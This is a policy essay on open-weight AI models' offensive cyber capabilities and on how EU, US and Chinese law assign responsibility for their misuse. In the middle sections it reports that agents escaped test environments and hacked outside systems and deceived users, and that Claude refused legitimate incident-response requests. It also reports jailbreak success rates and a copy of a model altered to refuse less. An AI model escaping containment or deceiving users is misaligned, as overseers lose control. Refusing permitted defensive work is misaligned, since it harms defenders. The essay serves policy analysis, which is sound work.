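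Defenders also face a second, much tighter deadline, because a security fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Attackers can compare the old code with the new. Working out an attack from this comparison used to take rare expertise, so most organisations had some time to install the fix first. Anthropic says this obstacle has largely gone. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Those attacks turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

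In October 2026 Epoch AI published similar results for GLM-5.3. Mozilla makes its code changes public before the update reaches users, and the researchers gave the model access to those changes. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, the model picked out the security fixes by itself and built an attack that could read any file on a computer when its user visited a web page. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours. Epoch AI puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per release.

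The published fixes alone were not enough for the attacks. To escape the part of the browser that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, the model also used a flaw that nobody had made public, which it rediscovered each time. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying the same approach on Chrome, without success.

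People who put off Chrome updates have less reason to feel safe. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known Chrome flaws, and the model combined the flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40.

The adaptation window gives defenders months to find old flaws, but once open models can do this work, users may have only a day or two to install each new fix. A programme that finds thousands of flaws also produces thousands of fixes for attackers to study, and organisations that are slow to update could be worse off than if the flaws had stayed hidden. Epoch AI recommends that software makers shorten the time between publishing a code change and delivering it to users. It also advises against fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine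 them.

### Equipment that can't be updated in time

A browser can update itself overnight, but a factory may have to stop production to update the computers that control its machines. The maker of an old security camera may no longer issue fixes, and some owners don't know which devices are on their network. In SecureWorld's *Alert*, a specialist in securing such devices argues that cheap open-weight hacking tools will hit industrial controls, cameras, door-access panels and building systems hardest, because their owners rarely update or monitor them. He works in the business of protecting this equipment, but his reasoning matches what models have been finding. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find exploitable flaws in the software of network-facing devices, as well as in wireless and graphics drivers.

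A longer adaptation window would do little to protect a camera that never gets an update. Its owner can disconnect it from the internet, keep it on a separate network from valuable systems, monitor its traffic for unusual activity, or replace it. None of these measures depends on knowing which flaw an attacker will use, so the owner can start before anyone has found one. But replacing equipment across a hospital or a water company can take years, much longer than any of the measured gaps.

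### Hugging Face's defence with an open model

The best-known case of an open-weight model helping defenders is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. The investigators turned to GLM-5.2, among other models, after Claude blocked their requests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

In an emergency, investigators can use an open model without a provider's permission, and they can examine stolen passwords or private customer data without sending them to another company. A hosted service that verified security teams in advance could avoid refusing many of their requests, but a company that hadn't applied before the attack would have to wait for approval while the intruders were still in its network.

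Open models are also cheaper. AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models solved every time. A small software project with no security budget could afford to check its code more often, but criminals would save just as much.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety non-profit SaferAI, told The Next Web that this was overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different organisations. Hugging Face employs many of the people who know most about running open models. A hospital that has never run one is more likely to benefit through its software suppliers, and only after it installs their updates.

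The case also doesn't show that every new release helps defenders more than attackers. GLM-5.2, which was already public in July, was useful even though it was well behind the best hosted models. That is a good reason to keep capable open models available, but a weaker reason to publish a model as soon as it can build exploits that earlier open models couldn't, since defenders could get the same help from a hosted model in the meantime, provided it didn't refuse their requests.

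### Attackers without a provider

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that soon after GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get the model to help with hacking. These posts show interest but are not evidence of successful attacks. The head of technology at the security company Armadin told Axios that attackers could also use the model after a break-in to find creative ways of moving through the victim's network.

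In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe thinks private use of such models may change criminals' work more than any single skill the models have. He argues that most of that work isn't held up by one difficult task, but an agent that nobody monitors could help with many tasks, from breaking in to staying hidden, so one person could supervise several attacks at once. Hugging Face could have cut off the 2025 malware that relied on its servers, but it couldn't do that to a group running its own copy of GLM-5.3.

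GLM-5.3's own refusals offer little protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Kumari reports that the team also made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that refused less and kept most of its ability. In Irregular's tests, the official version didn't refuse any attacks.

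*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concludes from such models that arguing over who may use Mythos has become pointless. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks, which Uren reads as an admission that governments can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users. He is right about abilities already in open models, but Glasswing's partners had about five months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and the fixes they made in that time still protect the people who installed them.

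### Hosted models have attacked real systems too

OpenAI kept the weights private and had full control of the models, but its agents still escaped their test and broke into Hugging Face. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* mentions that Anthropic and independent security researchers disclosed similar cases in the same weeks, in which agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. When The Straits Times reported on GLM-5.3, it had found no evidence that agents built on Chinese models had independently escaped their operators' control, although studies had documented such agents deceiving users and trying to get around restrictions.

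Criminals and spies have also misused hosted models. Saxe points to Anthropic's reports on a criminal who used Claude to run much of an extortion campaign and on the first espionage campaign that AI largely carried out. Those attackers needed accounts and faced filters and monitoring, but still got useful work out of the model before Anthropic stopped them.

Anthropic could at least close those accounts, and a company can shut down its own escaped agent once someone notices it. If an attacker runs GLM-5.3 on rented machines, the victim usually has to detect the intrusion and find out who was behind it.

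## Who the law holds responsible when anyone can run the model

Someone who uses a downloaded model to break into a hospital's network breaks the law, as they would with any other tool. But the police may never identify them, or may trace them to a country that won't hand them over. Lawmakers therefore also look to people who are easier to find: the developer, anyone who alters the model, and the companies that distribute or host it.

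| Who carries the duty | Example | Can they still meet it once copies are public? |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce severe risks | Only partly, since they can't change or recall other people's copies |
| Anyone who modifies the model | An EU guideline treats someone who retrains a model heavily as the developer of the new version | Yes, but few modifications are large enough to count |
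| Host or distributor | A proposed US ban would make them stop offering models that fail safety tests | Yes, on their own services |
| End user | Criminal law forbids hacking and fraud | Yes, but the police have to find them |

### What the EU asks of the original developer

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Each developer must have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data, and write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer can skip the technical documentation if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify.

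The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations, although the developer can argue that its model is an exception. According to the Act's preamble, openness alone is not enough to exempt such a model, and compliance may be harder to secure after an open release. Publishing the weights lets other people examine a model, but they may not have checked whether it helps with weapons.

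ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the most heavily trained Chinese models used about 2×10^25 FLOP. That is twice the EU threshold, so the exemption probably doesn't cover the strongest Chinese open-weight models.

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide from the EU body that supervises these models. Signatories send the office a risk report before they put a model on the market. They also commit to protecting the weights from theft until they publish them. A model weaker than one already downloadable is exempt from this security commitment. The exemption applies the marginal-risk argument, and it means that one company's release can free another company from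 the commitment for a weaker model.

Other parts of the Code are harder for a publisher of open weights to follow. Signatories promise safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. Trained refusals don't meet that standard. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse after an open release, and places more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warnings to companies that use the model.

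Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

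A recall order would not remove other people's copies of an open-weight model, so the threat of a fine is most useful before release, when the developer can still change or withhold the model.

### California's vetoed shutdown rule and the laws that followed

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train, and it required developers to be able to shut them down completely. Many people in the open-source community objected that nobody could shut down a published model. Legislators amended the bill so that this requirement covered only the copies and derivatives the developer controlled.

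The bill would still have made open release risky for the developer. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a model and its derivatives from creating an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Derivatives included other people's fine-tuned versions, and responsibility for one would have passed to the person who fine-tuned it only if they used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million doing so. A developer that hadn't taken reasonable care before release could therefore have been held responsible for a copy whose refusals a stranger had removed.

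Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and did not account for whether people would use a model in a high-risk setting. Just Security cites the intense backlash against the bill as one reason other AI policies have left out open models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but has no shutdown rule and doesn't hold developers responsible for derivatives. A developer must publish a report when it releases a model above the threshold, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The state can fine them up to $1 million per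 violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

A developer can publish these documents whether or not it publishes the weights. Reporting incidents is harder for a developer that releases weights, because it may never learn what people do with their own copies. The laws also don't cover most of the leading open-weight models. As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model is thought to have reached California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to ChinaTalk. By that estimate, the law would not cover GLM-5.3, which can build working attacks by itself.

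### Washington's unpublished testing framework

In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence on the risks, decide in advance what would count as a warning sign, and be ready to act. NTIA wrote the report under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

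In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. Officials described the details to companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. They said the tests would not apply to open-weight models from Chinese developers, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports an exemption for open models.

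The government finalised the framework that month but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so no public text settles whether the exemption also covers American open models. It appears to, according to MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), which gives Meta as an example. In a cybersecurity test, Meta's hosted Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy argues that Meta's plan to publish the next version's weights is no reason to exempt it from such tests.

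His objection is good, because Meta can't undo an open release. The government's own staff test some open models anyway. CAISI helped assess Kimi K3 days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, but Moonshot had no duty to wait for the results or act on them.

MacCarthy also says the programme is voluntary in name only, because companies that don't cooperate risk export controls or other intervention. Anthropic's experience in June makes that threat believable for companies with hosted models. The administration has less leverage over a company that has already published its weights.

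### China's draft export rules

China's government could forbid its companies to publish weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in releases such as Kimi K3. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source and openness, but also for security and controllability. Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. Open models bring Chinese developers customers and goodwill abroad, but a model that anyone can use for cyberattacks could also harm Chinese interests.

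On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. Companies would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any of three conditions: at least 10^26 FLOP of training, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk counts only four Chinese models since mid-2024 above the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3. The top-ten condition could cover many more, because the draft doesn't specify which ranking to use.

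How the draft treats a model depends on how it leaves China.

| How people abroad get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or API | No export licence needed |
| The developer runs it on its own servers abroad | Counts as an export, but may get an automatic licence |
| The developer gives a foreign customer the weights privately | Counts as an export and generally needs a licence |
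| The developer publishes the weights | Simplified procedures, such as an automatic licence |
| The weights are already public | Not covered |

A private sale to one foreign company could therefore face closer scrutiny than publication to the world. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, describes open releases as approved immediately on filing. If officials apply the process that way, they will know what companies publish but stop very little of it.

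According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), China would ban some exports outright, including AI technology for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure or core government systems, and models trained on the country's most sensitive category of data.

The licensing rules were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But a temporary duty to register exports took effect on 16 October. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm, says in its guide *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the duty covers licensing model weights for use abroad, including deals already under way. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to an account affiliated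 with state television cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

Developers may already be changing their models in response. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive cyber skills and better defensive ones. Alibaba also kept the weights of its newest flagship private, though possibly for commercial reasons. Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the scaled-back models, still beat leading hosted models at software engineering in Amazon's published results, so cutting back attack skills may reduce a model's programming ability less than many people feared. For an open model, it also matters whether someone can restore those skills by fine-tuning the weights.

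The draft also gives companies reasons to work around it. ChinaTalk points out that they could publish large models before the rules become final, or build models with just under two trillion parameters.

### People who modify a model

Under EU law, some responsibility can pass from the original developer to someone who modifies the model. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, that person becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Code of Practice says the new provider's documentation duties should cover only the modification.

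Hardly anyone who removes safeguards will reach that limit, so a person who publishes an "uncensored" version of a model will almost never become its provider under the guideline. The heaviest fine-tuning attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment used about 300 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training. For the same model, the computing power needed rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the attack took about 0.05% of the original amount, and the limit is around 600 times higher. Removing refusals usually takes even less computing power.

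Lowering the limit would extend the law to thousands of hospitals, universities and hobbyists who fine-tune models for harmless purposes. A better rule might depend on what the change does, for example by placing duties on people who knowingly publish a version without its safeguards. That rule would still need exceptions for researchers who remove refusals to find out what a model can do.

Product liability covers some of the cases that the AI Act leaves out. The EU's revised directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A company that substantially modifies a product and sells it can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is responsible for defects in that product. This should help someone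 harmed by a faulty medical chatbot, but it does little for the victim of a criminal who used a model.

### Hosts, distributors and export controls

MacCarthy wants developers to safety-test every capable model and the US to ban models that fail. He expects the ban to work mainly through platforms such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because American law can reach them. A banned model would still exist, but people would have to look for it where stolen credit cards are sold, and ordinary companies would stay away.

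A legal ban would make the model harder to find because it would bind every American platform. The usual objection is that it would stop only honest Americans, while criminals download the model elsewhere. Copies would probably reappear on other sites, as they did after Civitai banned models of real people. The ban would work best on models too large to run on a home computer.

Under a ban on Chinese models, hosts would need clear instructions about altered versions. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how such a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. It recommends that regulators and prosecutors instead "focus on conduct, not code".

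SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out computing power to check the identity of any customer buying enough to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. This could have covered people who ran the weights on large rented clusters, as well as those who trained models, although running even Kimi K3 takes far less computing power than the bill's threshold.

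Export law can also regulate who gets a model or the means to build one. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced controls on the weights of advanced closed models but, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* confirms, not on those of open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that the rule left them out because nobody can practically contain weights after publication. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

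The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was therefore not based on a specific rule about model weights. Harvard Law Review says that export law is a strained fit for the order and that no single legal regime squarely supports it. The Commerce Department sent the order as an unpublished letter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right points. Requiring a licence for a file already on thousands of computers achieves nothing, but a government can still control chips before a developer trains a model, or act against a company that sells access to it. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the US government seemed certain to add some Chinese technology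 companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell them. Listing them would put pressure on the developers without trying to recall their models.

Controls on chips have had mixed results. ChinaTalk says Chinese developers remain short of computing power, and their largest training runs are about a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Yet within five months, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks. A White House official has accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips, and if he is right, some chips are getting past the controls. The controls probably delay strong open models, which gives defenders more time, but they haven't prevented such models.

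### The person who uses the model

The best argument for regulating conduct is that laws against hacking, fraud and making weapons apply in the same way whether the offender used an open model, a hosted one or none at all. These laws don't depend on a FLOP threshold or on who altered the weights, and publishing a model doesn't make them obsolete.

Enforcement is the weak point in holding users responsible. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Each of those countries can prosecute the hackers only if it can identify and arrest them, which is harder if they ran a private copy, because no provider has their account details or logs. Punishment also comes too late if the harm is a pandemic.

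Companies that use open models lawfully can have duties too. National Law Review warns that a business subject to US export controls could violate them by how it uses a Chinese model. Such a company is likely to comply because it has assets and a legal department, but people worry more about other users.

### Who should pay

A widely used principle in the economics of law, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, places responsibility on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For open-weight models, which party that is depends on the harm. An email provider can block phishing much more cheaply than a developer can build a model that refuses to write emails. But a developer can remove child sexual abuse images from its training data once, while platforms and charities would otherwise have to deal with the model's output for years.

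The answer can also change over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer could prevent a certain harm by spending $1 million on filtering before release, and that otherwise 5,000 companies would each have to spend $1,000 on defences. The developer can prevent the harm for $4 million less than the companies can. But if an equally capable model without the filter is already public, the companies have to spend the $5 million anyway, and the developer's $1 million achieves very little. The first developer to publish a dangerous capability therefore creates costs that later ones don't, and a fair rule would treat it more strictly.

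Placing every duty on the developer can give everyone else an excuse. A host could point to the developer's safety report when a customer misuses the model, even if the host had ignored complaints. Users were able to digitally undress women with Grok because xAI set weak limits on its service, and testing the weights would not have fixed those limits. Heavy liability could also stop universities and small companies from publishing useful models, since they couldn't afford to insure against what strangers might do with them.

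If all the duties fall on those downstream of the developer, the developer gains customers and attention from a release while other people pay for the defences. A hospital that has to replace its old cameras because attackers can now run GLM-5.3 had no say in the model's release. A levy on large developers could help pay for security updates and DNA screening, but it would be hard to collect from foreign companies that give their models away.

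Hosts should probably carry more responsibility than they do now, such as the duty to monitor and report misuse that Narayanan and Kapoor propose. A host can see patterns that the developer can't, and it earns money from the customer. But customers who object to monitoring can move to a host abroad or run a small model themselves.

A safe harbour would reward companies that meet set conditions by protecting them from certain legal claims, instead of penalising those that don't. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given developers a defence against some injury lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their model. For an open release, the conditions could include testing the model with its refusals removed and publishing the results. The protection would have to lapse if the developer hid a known danger, and the certifier would need to be independent enough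 to refuse to certify a developer that is paying it.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a different bargain. The leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would give businesses an alternative to Chinese models, which the institute considers a security risk. The bargain wouldn't protect a laboratory from lawsuits over harm, and the schedule could pressure evaluators to approve a model on time. It would work better if laboratories had to cancel the release of any model that failed its evaluation but kept their antitrust protection.

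None of these arrangements would bind a developer in Beijing that sells nothing in the United States. The first company an American court can easily reach may be the host that offers the developer's model. If the host were partly liable for foreseeable misuse on its service, it would have a reason to ask for test results before adding a model, and a foreign developer that wanted American customers would have a reason to supply them.
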